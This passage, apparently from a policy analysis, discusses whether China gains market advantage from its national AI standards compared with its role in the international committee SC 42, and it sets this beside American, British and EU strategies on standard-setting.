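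The case for market advantage is therefore stronger for these translated national standards than for China's work in SC 42, where competitors help to write the text. Alibaba gains early knowledge and some influence from having an engineer lead the guidance on generative AI, but Western companies have the same opportunity when their employees edit standards. China's ambitions are not unusual either. A World Internet Conference report led by CAICT describes American efforts to keep a dominant position in global standards and a British strategy to help write them. The EU has less need to persuade other countries, because any company that wants to sell high-risk AI there has to meet its rules.
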